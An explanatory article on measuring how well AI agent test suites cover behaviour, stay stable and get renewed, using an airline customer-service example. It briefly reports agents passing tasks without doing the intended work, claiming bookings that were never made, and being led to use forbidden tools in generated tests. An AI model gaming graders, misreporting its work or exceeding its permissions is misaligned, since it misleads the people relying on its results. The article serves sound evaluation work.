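# Checking whether an AI test suite still works: coverage of behaviour, stability over time and renewal

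## Test suites for AI agents and the measures used to check them

A test suite for an AI agent is a set of tasks and a means of grading them. An organisation uses it to find out how well the agent does its job before people rely on it. An agent here is an AI model that works on a task over several steps by calling tools, such as a database search or a payment system. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) lists decisions that depend on the results, including whether to deploy an agent, widen its scope, roll it back or grant it autonomy.

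A test suite is a measuring instrument, and it can be faulty or wear out. It may never have covered the behaviour that later causes trouble, its grading may be wrong, or it may have worked well when the team wrote it but give them very little information two years later. A meta-metric measures the suite, or the people and procedures around it, rather than the agent.

### From task to pass rate

Each task in an evaluation consists of a starting situation, a request and a criterion for success. For an airline's customer-service agent, the starting situation might be a test database that holds a booking for a Tuesday flight. The request might come from a simulated customer who wants to move the flight to Thursday, and the criterion might be that the booking ends up on a Thursday flight at the right price. In one run of the task, called a trial, the testing software resets the database, passes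 on the request and lets the agent work. The transcript is the full record of the trial, including every tool call and its result. A grader, which can be a program, another model or a person, decides whether the trial passes. The pass rate is the share of trials that pass.

Most of this vocabulary matches *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a practical guide from the AI company Anthropic, which also separates the transcript from the outcome. An agent can write that it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation, and a grader that reads only the closing message would pass it. Checking the outcome has difficulties too. In a flight-booking task from the public benchmark τ²-bench, Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 failed even though it found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the task's writers had foreseen.

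The same agent can also pass a task in one run and fail it in the next, because a model's output varies. El Filali and Bedar give the example of an agent that succeeds in 70% of its trials at rebooking a flight. In three independent attempts, it has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.3³) and a 34% chance of succeeding every time (0.7³). The 97% figure may be the relevant one for a programmer who can pick the best of three drafts, but the 34% figure is more relevant to airline customers, who can't choose among attempts.

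### The agent harness and the evaluation harness

In the literature, "harness" can mean either of two pieces of software that surround the model during a test. The agent harness turns the model into an agent by giving it prompts, tools, memory and permissions. The evaluation harness runs the tests, records what the agent does and grades it. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) describes the evaluation harness as wrapping the agent and the agent harness as wrapping the model.

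In *What makes a harness a harness*, De Macedo (2026) traces the word "harness" from the tack of a draught horse to the scripts programmers use to test ordinary code, and from there to AI. He distinguishes two modern senses by their loops. An evaluation harness has an outer loop that goes from task to task and collects scores. An agent harness has an inner loop within a single task, in which the model reasons, acts, observes the result and chooses its next step. El Filali and Bedar use the word both for the infrastructure that lets a model act as an agent and for the sandbox that keeps the trials reproducible.

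The ambiguity of "harness" causes problems when a score changes, because "we changed the harness" can mean a change to the agent or to the test. Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing published research, and later 95%. According to Anthropic, the first score was low partly because a grader rejected the answer 96.12 when it expected 96.124991…, some task descriptions were ambiguous, and some tasks involved randomness that made exact reproduction impossible. The second run also used a less constrained agent harness. The 53-point gain therefore reflects both a repaired test and a changed agent, and the two scores alone cannot show how much each contributed.

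### A pass rate and its margin of error

Suppose an airline has a customer-service agent with 10 tools for jobs such as searching for flights, changing a booking and issuing a refund. The airline tests the agent once on each of 200 tasks, and the agent passes 180. The last column of the table gives a range of uncertainty.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Passed | Pass rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
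| Bookings | 140 | 133 | 95% | 90–98% |
| Changes | 48 | 37 | 77% | 63–87% |
| Refunds | 12 | 10 | 83% | 55–95% |
| All | 200 | 180 | 90% | 85–93% |

The overall figure is as high as 90% largely because bookings make up 70% of the suite. The agent fails one booking in 20 but nearly one change in four.

The range exists because the 200 tasks are a sample of what customers might ask. Another 200 from the same source would have given a somewhat different rate, and the standard error measures how far such rates typically scatter around the true one. For a pass rate p on N independent tasks it is

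SE = √(p(1 − p)/N) = √(0.9 × 0.1/200) ≈ 0.021,

or 2.1 percentage points. The textbook 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from 85.8% to 94.2%. If the airline drew many fresh samples of tasks and computed an interval from each, about 95% of those intervals should contain the agent's true rate on the whole pool.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against this shortcut for small test sets. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the textbook formula when samples are large.) In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The airline's 12 refund tasks show a cruder failure: the formula gives a range from 62% to 104%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which the table uses. With z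 = 1.96, the Wilson interval has

centre = (p + z²/2N) / (1 + z²/N)

half-width = z √(p(1 − p)/N + z²/4N²) / (1 + z²/N).

For 180 passes out of 200, the interval is 85.1% to 93.4%, with both ends within one percentage point of the textbook answer. For the refunds, it is 55% to 95%. This range includes only possible pass rates, but it is so wide that the airline knows little about how well its agent handles refunds.

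Both formulas assume that the tasks are independent. If the 200 tasks were 100 pairs of near-duplicates that always passed or failed together, the airline would have only 100 independent pieces of evidence, and the standard error would rise to 3 points. *EmailBench* (2026), a benchmark of office e-mail tasks for agents, notes that its Wilson intervals treat its 206 scenarios as independent samples. The pass rate on the fixed suite itself is exact and needs no interval. NIST, the US standards institute, used a more elaborate method in its report AI 800-3. It applied generalised linear mixed models, a family of regressions that can give each task its own difficulty, to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. In many cases, the mixed models gave more precise estimates of uncertainty than current techniques do.

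Better statistics still account only for chance in which tasks were drawn. Suppose none of the 200 tasks involves a child who travels alone. With 2,000 tasks of the same sort and the same pass rate, the textbook interval would narrow to about 89–91%, but the airline would learn nothing more about how the agent handles children who travel alone.

The interval doesn't account for grading errors either. If the grader passed 12 trials in which the agent promised a refund but never issued it, the agent succeeded only 168 times, or 84%, which is below the bottom of the range. Adding more tasks with the same grader would only make the airline more confident in the wrong number. A grader that is accurate now may also not stay accurate. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) show in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* that agents can pass tasks without doing the intended work, and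 argue that flaws which once seemed harmless can become exploitable as agents improve.

The interval describes one version of the agent on one date, so it does not cover what happens after the airline rewrites its refund policy or the supplier replaces the model.

### Four questions about a test suite

Meta-metrics go after what the interval leaves out. They answer four questions:

- Do the tests reach the behaviour? The airline can list what its agent does, or should refuse to do, and count how much of the list at least one trial has exercised. That share is the suite's coverage.
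- Do they catch faults? A task can lead the agent through a refund and still pass it when it refunds the wrong amount. Testers can find this out by planting known faults in a copy of the agent and counting how many make a test fail.
- Do their readings hold still? An unchanged agent on unchanged tasks should score about the same next month, give or take chance.
- Do they still separate good agents from worse ones? Once every serious candidate scores near 100%, a state known as saturation, the suite can no longer help the airline choose between them.

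A suite can do well on some measures and badly on others. For example, it could cover every behaviour on the list but use graders so lenient that they pass almost anything, which would also keep its scores stable. Saturation is also less of a problem for some suites than for others. Anthropic distinguishes capability tests, which should start with a low pass rate, from regression tests, which check that an agent still does what it used to do and should stay near 100%. A capability test stops being a useful guide to improvement once an agent reaches the maximum score, but a team wants that score on a regression test, provided that the test would fail if something broke.

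### Harness decay

"Harness decay" has no standard definition, but the idea is familiar. El Filali and Bedar list the decay of suites that nobody owns and maintains among the common causes of misleading agent scores. A workable definition is the gradual loss of an evaluation harness's (not an agent harness's) ability to tell acceptable from unacceptable behaviour. A score does not show this ability directly.

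One of the two signs of decay is a score that changes although the agent has not. For example, the flights in the airline's test database might now be in the past, so the agent correctly declines to book them but the grader marks it down. Or the supplier of a model used as a grader might update it, and the new version might be stricter about tone.

The other sign is a score that stays high although the agent or its use has changed. Suppose that after a summer of cancellations, 40% of the airline's customers want a booking, 40% a change and 20% a refund. With the pass rates in the table, the agent would now succeed with about 85.4% of them (0.4 × 95% + 0.4 × 77% + 0.2 × 83%). The suite's score would stay at 90%, because 70% of its tests are still bookings. This is probably the more dangerous of the two signs, because people are more likely to investigate a falling score than a steady 90% they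 were hoping for.

Neither sign proves decay. Scores also move by chance, and an agent can change a good deal and still deserve its 90%.

The closest parallel that researchers have measured is in fuzzing, which tests software with huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. A fuzz harness is the small program that feeds those inputs to the code under test. In *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation*, Görz, Schilling and colleagues (2026) followed 342 open-source projects on Google's OSS-Fuzz platform through 9,609 harness versions, and asked whether the harnesses reached less of the code and found fewer bugs as the projects grew. On average the harnesses held up well, losing only a little coverage over several years. However, about 5% of fuzz targets, the individual entry points into a program, lost more than five percentage points of code coverage within six months of their last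 update. Such losses can go unnoticed. A 2024 security review of the widely used program cURL found that its developers had drastically cut their fuzzing coverage by accident.

The 5% figure can't safely be applied to agents. A fuzz harness tests code, and lines of code are easy to count, whereas an agent test involves a model whose behaviour varies from run to run, customers whose habits change, and often a grader that is itself a model. But an agent test suite, like a fuzz harness, can keep running every day without errors while it tests less and less of what matters.

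### The lack of an adequacy standard

Görz and colleagues could measure degradation because fuzzing has two agreed measures, code coverage and bugs found. Ordinary software testing has similar measures, including the share of code statements or branches that the tests run and the share of planted defects that they catch. Testers call these measures adequacy criteria and use them to help judge when a suite is thorough enough.

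Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) report in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that no widely accepted standard exists for judging whether an agent's tests are adequate. Conventional criteria do not capture what matters in an agent, such as which tools it picks, in what order, and how it uses its memory. A new criterion would also have to allow for randomness, since one run of a scenario may not show how the agent usually handles it. For now, practitioners choose edge cases from their knowledge of the field, sample transcripts, group similar requests or set an acceptable failure rate. Huo and colleagues regard these as project-specific judgments that make it hard to compare testing across projects. Their checklist for organisations nonetheless includes a report on test adequacy, based on proxies such as the variety of transcripts and the number of failure types the tests cover.

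Practice looks uneven too. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and Shin, 2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects and found that their checks mostly confirm basic functions and restrain high-risk actions, which gives only partial protection. Official guidance does not yet set a standard for agent test suites. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on a draft about language models until the end of March 2026, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), which Singapore's AI Safety Institute hosts, puts agent evaluations outside its scope, though it says many of its practices apply to them. An airline that wants to claim its 200 tasks are enough must therefore list what the tasks should cover and decide for itself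 how much of that list is sufficient.

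## Listing the agent's behaviours and measuring how many the tests reach

To calculate its suite's coverage, the airline first makes a behaviour list by choosing a unit, such as tools or policy rules, and writing down every item of that kind. The team then labels the transcripts to show which items each trial reached, and divides the number of items reached by the length of the list. It also looks into the items that no trial reached.

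The choice of unit can change measured coverage a great deal. Suppose the 200 tasks lead the airline's agent to call 8 of its 10 tools, and create situations in which 27 of the 60 rules in the airline's policy apply. Coverage is then 80% by tools and 45% by rules.

Public benchmarks show the same effect. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, mapped 43 agent benchmarks, with 72,342 tasks in total, to a US government catalogue of occupations. Together the benchmarks reached 56.5% of the catalogue's work domains but 85.4% of its skills, because a skill such as getting information comes up in almost any job. The percentages match 13 of 23 broad job families and 35 of 41 skills. Coverage of the hundreds of individual occupations in the catalogue would probably be lower.

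A benchmark with more tasks does not necessarily cover more domains. In the same study, GDPval reached 47.8% of the domains with 220 tasks, while WebShop, a benchmark of 12,251 online shopping tasks, reached 8.7%.

### What each unit misses

| Unit | Items on the airline's list | What the unit misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The 10 tools | How the agent uses a tool, such as the amount it refunds |
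| Sequences of actions | Check the fare, change the flight, charge the card | Whether the airline allows that sequence |
| Permissions and hand-overs | The booking agent may not issue refunds | Whether the customer got the right answer |
| Written rules | The 60 policy rules | Expectations that nobody wrote down |
| Kinds of request | Bookings, changes, refunds | Different actions in response to the same request |
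| Hazards | A child stranded at an airport | Ordinary mistakes, and dangers nobody thought of |

Tools are the easiest unit to measure, because the list already exists and a program can count them. Measuring sequences of calls is more informative, but nobody can write out every possible sequence. An agent that checks the fare rules before it changes a booking calls the same tools as one that checks them afterwards, but only the first order protects the customer. Huo and colleagues also suggest covering memory states and side effects on the environment, which would show, for example, whether any test involves a returning customer whose earlier complaint the agent has stored.

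Permissions and hand-overs matter most when several agents share the work. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) represents such a system as a graph and lists four kinds of item: the agents, the tools each agent may use, the tools it must not use, and the hand-overs between agents. The paper's worked example is a small airline customer-service system in which one agent receives the customer, another answers questions about flights and a third changes seats. The system has two tools, and its list has 13 items: 3 agents, 2 permitted tool uses, 4 forbidden tool uses and 4 hand-overs.

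Kahani and Bagherzadeh count a prohibition on using a tool as covered only if the transcript contains an explicit sign of it, such as a refusal or a blocked call. If a customer asks only about baggage, the agent has no reason to change a seat, so the absence of a seat change is no evidence that a ban on seat changes works. Their formula also gives an empty list of prohibitions 100% coverage by convention, so a team that has not written down its prohibitions would appear to have tested them all.

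An item on the list can also be too broad. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that proposes two reassignments of military units. One moves a maintenance team, and the other moves the unit that screens the main force, an hour before the main force commits itself. A tester who files both under "unit reassignment" and samples only one may never see the dangerous case. Similarly, "change a booking" could include both moving a businessman to a later flight and moving a child off her parents' flight. The airline should split this item, because an item is only useful if testing one member gives evidence about the others.

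Some lists overlap so much that one is enough. *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Franco-Vivo, 2025) measured coverage of both scenarios and situations in simulated tests of self-driving cars, and found that the scenario results added nothing to the situation results. The airline's tools and rules do not overlap in this way, as the gap between 80% and 45% coverage shows. The airline would do best to use the written rules as its main list and the tools as a quick check, and keep a short separate list of hazards.

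### Turning written instructions into a list

Policy documents mix rules with examples, explanations and author names, so somebody has to extract the testable part. *Skill Coverage* (Tan, Huang and Sun, 2026) describes a procedure for doing this with skills, reusable documents that tell an agent how to do a certain kind of job, such as editing spreadsheets. A language model reads the document and proposes rules in the form "when X, the agent shall Y". People then discard background material, merge duplicates and split any rule that makes two demands. Each rule keeps a link to the sentence it came from.

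The airline's policy might say that refunds on non-refundable fares need a supervisor's approval and must go to the original card. This gives two rules. When a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable fare, the agent shall get a supervisor's approval. When the agent issues a refund, it shall pay the original card.

In this scheme, a trial covers a rule if X, the "when" half, happens, and the agent passes if it then does Y, the "shall" half. If X happens and the agent fails to do Y, the rule still counts as covered, because otherwise a suite's coverage would fall whenever it caught a mistake. Tan and colleagues also give no credit for an instruction that is only in the agent's prompt, or for an agent's unsupported claim that it complied.

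Suppose the airline's agent followed 24 of the 27 rules that came up and broke 3. The 3 broken rules require a change to the agent or to the wording of the policy, and the 33 rules that never came up need new tests. A pass rate of 90% doesn't show how many rules the agent broke or how many never came up.

### Checking the labels

Reading 200 transcripts against 60 rules means 12,000 judgments, so most teams will want a language model to do the labelling. Tan and colleagues first compared their model's labels with human ones. Two people labelled the same 359 rule-transcript pairs and agreed on whether the transcript covered the rule for 98.05% of them. The model agreed with the human labels for 88.58%. Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.96 between the two people and 0.77 between the model and the people. When the labels also had to include whether the agent passed, the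 model's agreement fell to 81.89%.

The difference between 98% and 89% shows that the task is clear enough for people and that the model is noticeably worse at it. If all its errors went in one direction, the measured coverage would be about 11 percentage points too high or too low, but errors in both directions would partly cancel out. All 359 transcripts came from one combination of agent and model, so the labeller may do better or worse on other combinations.

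If an airline counts a rule as covered when any trial reaches it, even a small rate of labelling errors can make most untested rules look tested. Suppose the labeller wrongly reports a rule as covered in 1% of transcripts, independently each time. Over 200 transcripts, the chance of at least one false report is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. An easy fix is to have the labeller cite the passage that shows the rule in action, and have a person confirm one such passage for each rule before it counts.

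### How much ordinary tasks reach

Tan and colleagues applied their procedure to SkillsBench, a benchmark of 87 tasks with 202 skill documents. The documents yielded 4,283 distinct rules. Five combinations of agent and model ran every task three times. On average, a run covered between 38.66% and 45.51% of the rules attached to its tasks, so a typical run left more than half of them untested. Merging the three runs of each task could only have raised the figures, since a rule missed in one run may come up in another.

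SkillsBench compares how agents perform with and without skills, and was not designed to exercise every instruction. Its result is therefore best read as an indication of how much a suite covers when its writers think about tasks rather than coverage, as the airline did when writing its 200 tests.

The agents' success rates were a poor guide to coverage. Claude Code with the model Opus 4.7 completed 52.87% of the tasks and had the lowest coverage, 38.66%. OpenHands with DeepSeek V4 Pro completed only 40.23% and had the highest, 45.51%. Within each combination, successful runs did cover more rules than failed ones, by about 10 points on average. (The levels behind that gap are hard to compare with the overall figures. For at least one combination, the overall average is lower than the averages for both successful and failed runs, so the two calculations must weight the rules differently.)

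Tan and colleagues then rewrote the skills to emphasise instructions that the agents had ignored, and reran the failed tasks. On average, 16% of the new attempts succeeded, ranging from 7.0% for the weakest combination to 30.7% for the strongest. Because the failed tasks came from a single run, some would probably have succeeded on a second attempt without the rewriting. The experiment still suggests that labels for individual rules can show a developer where to start repairing a skill.

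### AgentAssay's five measures

Rules require human judgment, but a program can compute some kinds of coverage directly from stored transcripts, without running the agent again. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, defines five:

- Tool coverage = tools used / tools available.
- Path coverage = distinct paths seen / estimated number of possible paths. A path is the sequence of actions and tool calls in one trial.
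- State coverage = 1 − e^(−n/λ), where n is the number of distinct states seen and λ is the number that the tester expects. A state combines the agent's place in its workflow, its stored variables and its recent conversation, all simplified into categories.
- Boundary coverage = extreme parameter values tried / all extreme values listed. For a booking tool, these might be one passenger and nine passengers.
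- Model coverage = models tested / models the agent should support.

The overall score is the geometric mean, the fifth root of the five numbers multiplied together.

Tool coverage is simple to interpret, but it counts one trivial call the same as a hundred varied ones. Bhardwaj acknowledges this and relies on boundary coverage to compensate. Boundary values help with numbers and dates, but not much with errors such as refunding an ordinary amount to the wrong passenger.

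Path coverage is the number of distinct paths seen divided by an estimate of the total. Bhardwaj's main estimate of the total is d + f₁²/(2f₂), where d is the number of distinct paths seen, f₁ the number seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. (The next section explains the reasoning.) Suppose the airline has seen 60 paths, 30 of them once and 15 of them twice. The estimate is 60 + 900/30 = 90, and coverage is 67%. If a new test then finds an unseen path, the estimate rises to 61 + 961/30 ≈ 93, and coverage falls to just under 66%. A team that rewards higher path coverage would penalise this useful test. Bhardwaj notes that such falls can occur in finite suites but fade as the number of observed paths grows.

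State coverage depends on λ, which the tester must choose. If the airline's tests have reached 50 states, coverage is 86% with λ = 25, 63% with λ = 50 and 39% with λ = 100. Bhardwaj calls this a "chicken-and-egg problem", since the tester needs test results to set the constant used to score them. Even if λ is right and the suite has reached every expected state, coverage is only 1 − 1/e, or 63%. If λ stays the same, the measure can show that a suite is reaching more states than it did last month, but the percentage itself means little.

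The geometric mean has two problems. Suppose tool coverage is 80%, path coverage 67%, state coverage 63%, boundary coverage 20% and model coverage 100%, which gives an overall score of about 58%. If the airline runs its agent on only one model, model coverage is 100% from the first trial however good or bad the tests are, yet including it raises the overall score from about 51% to 58%. If the suite tries no boundary values, the overall score is zero, the same as for a suite with no tests, and improving the other four parts cannot raise it.

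Bhardwaj chose this mean so that a strong part could not hide a missing one. A table of the five figures would also prevent that, and it would show which part is missing.

Bhardwaj also proposes that suites with higher coverage find more faults, and says the paper's experiments confirm this. In the relevant experiments, Bhardwaj ran 5,250 trials and reported tokens, cost and response time, but did not compare the faults found by suites with different coverage. Bhardwaj leaves tests with deliberately introduced regressions to a later version. Planting faults can answer the separate question of whether a suite detects a fault in a behaviour it covers.

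### Coverage of the agent harness's code

Developers also write ordinary software tests for the agent harness, and code coverage still works as a measure of these. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examined ten popular open-source agent systems, focusing on the code that depends on the model's output, such as the code that reads a proposed tool call and decides whether to carry it out. This code made up 22% of the lines on average. The developers' tests reached 44.27% of those lines and 41.18% of the branches (the alternative routes at each decision in the code).

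Line coverage varied widely between agents, from 5% for RD-Agent, a research agent, to 93% for Kimi Code, a coding agent. Xiong and colleagues attribute Kimi Code's result to reusable test tools that imitate a model's replies, the sequence of an interaction and the surrounding services. Developers can use these tools to put the code into an unusual state without waiting for a real model to cause it.

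They also examined 700 decision points by hand. The tests tried every outcome at 26% of these points and missed 50% of them entirely. Code that handles tool calls had 38% of its decision points fully tested, compared with 18% for code that recovers from errors and 14% for code that coordinates the agent's work. Tool calls have a fixed format, so a developer can easily write valid and invalid examples, while errors and coordination depend on what has happened earlier in the run.

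These figures come from software tests, mostly with imitation models, and don't measure how many policy rules a real agent has faced. The airline could run every line of its refund code without testing how its agent responds to a customer who lies about a cancelled flight. The agent could also pass all 200 tasks without running the code that handles failed payments, if no payment failed during the trials. The airline needs to cover both the code and the policy rules, and should report the two separately.

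### Weighting results by real traffic

Coverage counts each item once, however often customers need it. The pass rate depends on the suite's mix of requests, as the summer of cancellations showed. If the airline's logs for an ordinary month contain 50% bookings, 30% changes and 20% refunds, the 90% pass rate, reweighted to match, becomes

0.5 × 95% + 0.3 × 77% + 0.2 × 83% ≈ 87%.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends this adjustment wherever usage logs allow it. It argues that AI models are unevenly reliable, so a benchmark that weights every region of the task space equally will look too optimistic. In its mathematical model, users land more often in the wide regions between points the AI knows well, where it is least reliable. The average error variance that users meet is (1 + CV²) times the benchmark's figure, where CV is the standard deviation of the regions' widths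 divided by their mean. In the baseline case CV is 1, so users meet twice the error variance that the benchmark gives.

The wrong mix can also change which agent looks better. Suppose a rival agent passes 123 of the 140 bookings, 43 of the 48 changes and 11 of the 12 refunds. It scores 88.5% on the suite, below the current agent's 90%. Weighted by traffic, it scores 89%, above the current agent's 87%. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) proves a more general result for tasks of differing difficulty. The distance between the benchmark's mix and the target mix limits how far score differences can be distorted, and this limit helps determine whether a ranking is safe.

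Reweighting makes the result less precise. The airline's 12 refund tasks now count for a fifth of the result, and the standard error rises from 2.1 to about 3.0 percentage points. Those tasks account for more than half of the variance. With 60 refund tasks and the same pass rates, the standard error would drop to about 2.3 points. The comparison with the rival is therefore weak evidence until the airline writes more refund tasks.

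A company can also draw its tests directly from its traffic. Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026), in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, did this at T-Tech, where one language model serves over 200 internal applications. They started with about 100,000 requests from one month and measured how much the requests they chose differed from one another and how far the mix of those requests was from the mix in real traffic. For the mix they used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two sets have the same proportions and grows as the proportions diverge.

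Random sampling reproduced the traffic's mix of applications almost exactly, with a distance of 0.001, but it picked many near-duplicates because most requests came from templates in which only a name or a number changed. Its diversity score was 0.653. Always choosing the most different request raised diversity to 0.944 but badly distorted the mix of applications, to a distance of 0.683. The paper's own method grouped requests by template and gave each template a number of tests proportional to the square root of its frequency. It reached a diversity of 0.953 with a distance of 0.281.

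Making the number of tests proportional to the square root of traffic is a useful compromise. A template with 10,000 requests a month then gets ten times as many tests as one with 100, rather than a hundred times as many. The sample doesn't match the proportions of real traffic, so a team that wants to know its customers' average experience has to reweight the score.

### Rare and severe behaviours

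Traffic is a bad guide to how many tests a dangerous situation needs. Suppose one request in 2,000 concerns a child who travels alone. A suite of 200 tasks drawn at random from traffic would have about a 10% chance of including at least one such request. If the airline handles a million requests a year, its agent will receive about 500 of these requests a year.

A rare failure can cost more in total than a common one. Suppose a botched flight change costs the airline €30 and a stranded child costs it €100,000. Failed changes then cost 0.3 × 0.23 × €30, or about €2 per request. If the agent mishandles one in ten children who travel alone, those failures cost 0.0005 × 0.1 × €100,000, or €5 per request. These amounts are guesses, as such amounts usually are, and some people would object to pricing a stranded child. But the failures involving children cost more in total unless the cost per stranded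 child is below about €40,000.

The situation also needs more than one test. If an agent handles all of n independent trials correctly, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is roughly 3/n. Thirty clean trials can rule out a failure rate above about 10%, and 300 can rule out one above 1%. The airline may therefore need more tests for its worst hazards than for its most common request.

The airline should also consider severity when it interprets its coverage. Suppose that 10 of the 60 policy rules protect against severe harm, and that the tests reached 25 of the ordinary rules and 2 of the severe ones. If each severe rule counts five times as much as an ordinary one, coverage falls from 45% to 35%. Reporting that the tests reached 2 of the 10 severe rules is probably more useful, because that count doesn't depend on a choice of weight. The airline can then require the tests to reach all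 10 before a release, whatever the overall coverage.

Testers of self-driving cars deliberately look for rare events. In Franco-Vivo's simulations, software pedestrians tried to step into the car's path while it could still avoid them, and a test ended as soon as one did. With few pedestrians on the road, those with better decision-making produced more of these critical moments but lower situation coverage, because the tests ended before much else could happen. A tester who looked only at coverage would have rated these more useful tests lower.

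Tests of severe behaviour therefore need not resemble ordinary traffic. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On two measures, the harmful prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Passing a test built from these prompts is therefore not evidence about everyday use without some further assumption. A test of how an agent responds to criminals should be compared with real attacks rather than ordinary use, but no large public collection of real attacks exists, so the comparison can't show whether the prompts resemble them.

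### Writing tests for the gaps

The airline should find out why no trial reached an item before it writes new tests. One of its two unused tools might serve a lounge scheme that ended last year, in which case the airline should remove it from the agent. The list can also contain errors. In one of the ten agent systems that Kahani and Bagherzadeh studied, many of the unreached items listed as tools were hand-overs, which their test software could not call as tools.

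People or a language model can use the real gaps to decide which tests to write. Bhardwaj suggests choosing the coverage measure that is furthest below its target and writing a test to raise it. Kahani and Bagherzadeh use a language model to write a customer's message for each untested tool call or hand-over. The message should lead to that event without naming the tool or the agent. The software runs the message and checks the transcript for the event. If it did not occur, the model receives a record of what happened and tries again, up to five times.

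In one run, the aim was to make a general assistant hand over to a Spanish-speaking one. The first three messages asked for help with Spanish, and the assistant answered them itself. The fourth asked for a reply in Spanish or a connection to someone who could help in Spanish, and the assistant handed over. A person reading the first message would probably have accepted it as a good test of the hand-over, so the check has to use the transcript.

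Across all ten systems, this method reached 45 of 65 permitted tool uses and 31 of 41 hand-overs. (The paper's abstract gives 54 of 75 and 36 of 48, but its table of results adds up to the lower counts.) It did worst when the target was two or more hand-overs away. The model also wrote messages meant to make agents use forbidden tools, and 23 of 248 attempts succeeded, each revealing a fault to repair. The other 225 show only that one model found nothing in a single run of a limited search.

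*Coverage-Aware Test Generation for Conversational AI Agents* reports that when a model generates a large batch of tests at once, they concentrate on the most prominent topic in the agent's documents. The paper's system, Scenario Studio, keeps a map of what the agent can do and directs each new round of tests to the parts not yet reached. Its tests covered 86.6% of 127 reference queries for a general customer-support agent, compared with 15.7% for a standard one-pass generator. The system could also remove about a third of its scenarios with a slight gain in coverage. The airline should be careful about removing scenarios, because it needs repeated trials of severe behaviours even when they add nothing to coverage.

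There is direct evidence that this approach finds faults in the agent harness. Xiong and colleagues built a generator that targets untested code that depends on the model's output. It found 122 bugs in current versions of the systems they studied, 88 of them previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 by the time the paper appeared. Most of the studies of agent behaviour report coverage but do not count the faults that the extra tests uncovered.

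Tests written to fill gaps also change the mix of requests in the suite. If the airline adds a task for each of the 33 untested rules, unusual requests will make up more of the suite, and the raw pass rate may fall even if the agent hasn't changed. The airline should label the new tasks by kind of request and keep using the traffic weights for its headline figure. The new tasks would bring rule coverage to 100%, but that figure counts only the 60 rules on the airline's list.

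## Estimating the behaviours that nobody has listed

The airline took its 60 rules from a policy document, so the rules omit any situation its writers didn't anticipate. The airline can use real conversations to estimate how much is missing. Suppose it draws 400 transcripts at random from a month of customer traffic and sorts them by what the agent had to do, such as rebooking a missed connection or adding an infant to a ticket. The team assigns each transcript one type, adding a new type when no existing one fits. It ends up with 45 types, of which 12 appear in only one transcript and 4 in exactly two.

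The 12 types seen once are the best evidence about the types not seen at all. The team found each of the 12 partly by luck, so it has probably missed others that are about as rare. A type that appeared 90 times provides almost no information about what is missing.

Biologists have long had the same problem. In the early 1940s, the naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya, then asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species a return trip might find (Eriksson, *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, 2026). *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies the biologists' methods to software testing. It treats a test input as a captured animal, and what the program does with the input, such as the path it takes through the code, as the animal's species.

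### The chance that the next transcript shows something new

The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes and I. J. Good later published, needs only a simple thought experiment. Take one transcript out of the pile of 400 and check whether its type appears among the other 399. If it doesn't, the transcript would have surprised a team that had read only those 399. Now do the same for every transcript in turn. The surprises are exactly the transcripts whose type appears once in the whole pile, so there are 12 of them. A pile of 399 is almost the same as a pile of 400, so the chance that transcript 401 shows a new type is about

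f₁/n = 12/400 = 3%,

where f₁ is the number of types seen once and n the number of transcripts.

On average, f₁/n slightly overestimates the chance that the next transcript is new. If type i makes up a share pᵢ of all conversations, the average value of f₁/n is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹ over all types. The average chance that the next transcript is new is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, which is slightly smaller because the exponent is higher by one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which uses the same estimate to study false statements by AI models, cites a proof that the average excess is at most 1/n, or a quarter of a percentage point for the airline.

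Random variation in which transcripts were drawn matters more. A common approximation puts the standard error at √(f₁ + 2f₂)/n, where f₂ is the number of types seen twice. This gives √20/400, or 1.1 percentage points, and a 95% range of roughly 1% to 5%. Guarantees that hold for every possible mix of types are much looser. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the worst-case average squared error is about 0.61/n, which corresponds to an error of about 4 points with 400 transcripts. A formula in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* guarantees only that the estimate will be within 26 points of the truth 95% of the time.

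*How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) offers an estimator with far less bias than Good–Turing. The bias in the airline's Good–Turing estimate is already small compared with its sampling error, so reading more transcripts would improve the estimate more than switching estimators would.

### The number of types still missing

A 3% chance of something new could come from a few missing types or from a great many very rare ones. The Chao1 estimate, named after the statistician Anne Chao, puts the number of missing types at

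f₁²/(2f₂) = 12²/(2 × 4) = 18.

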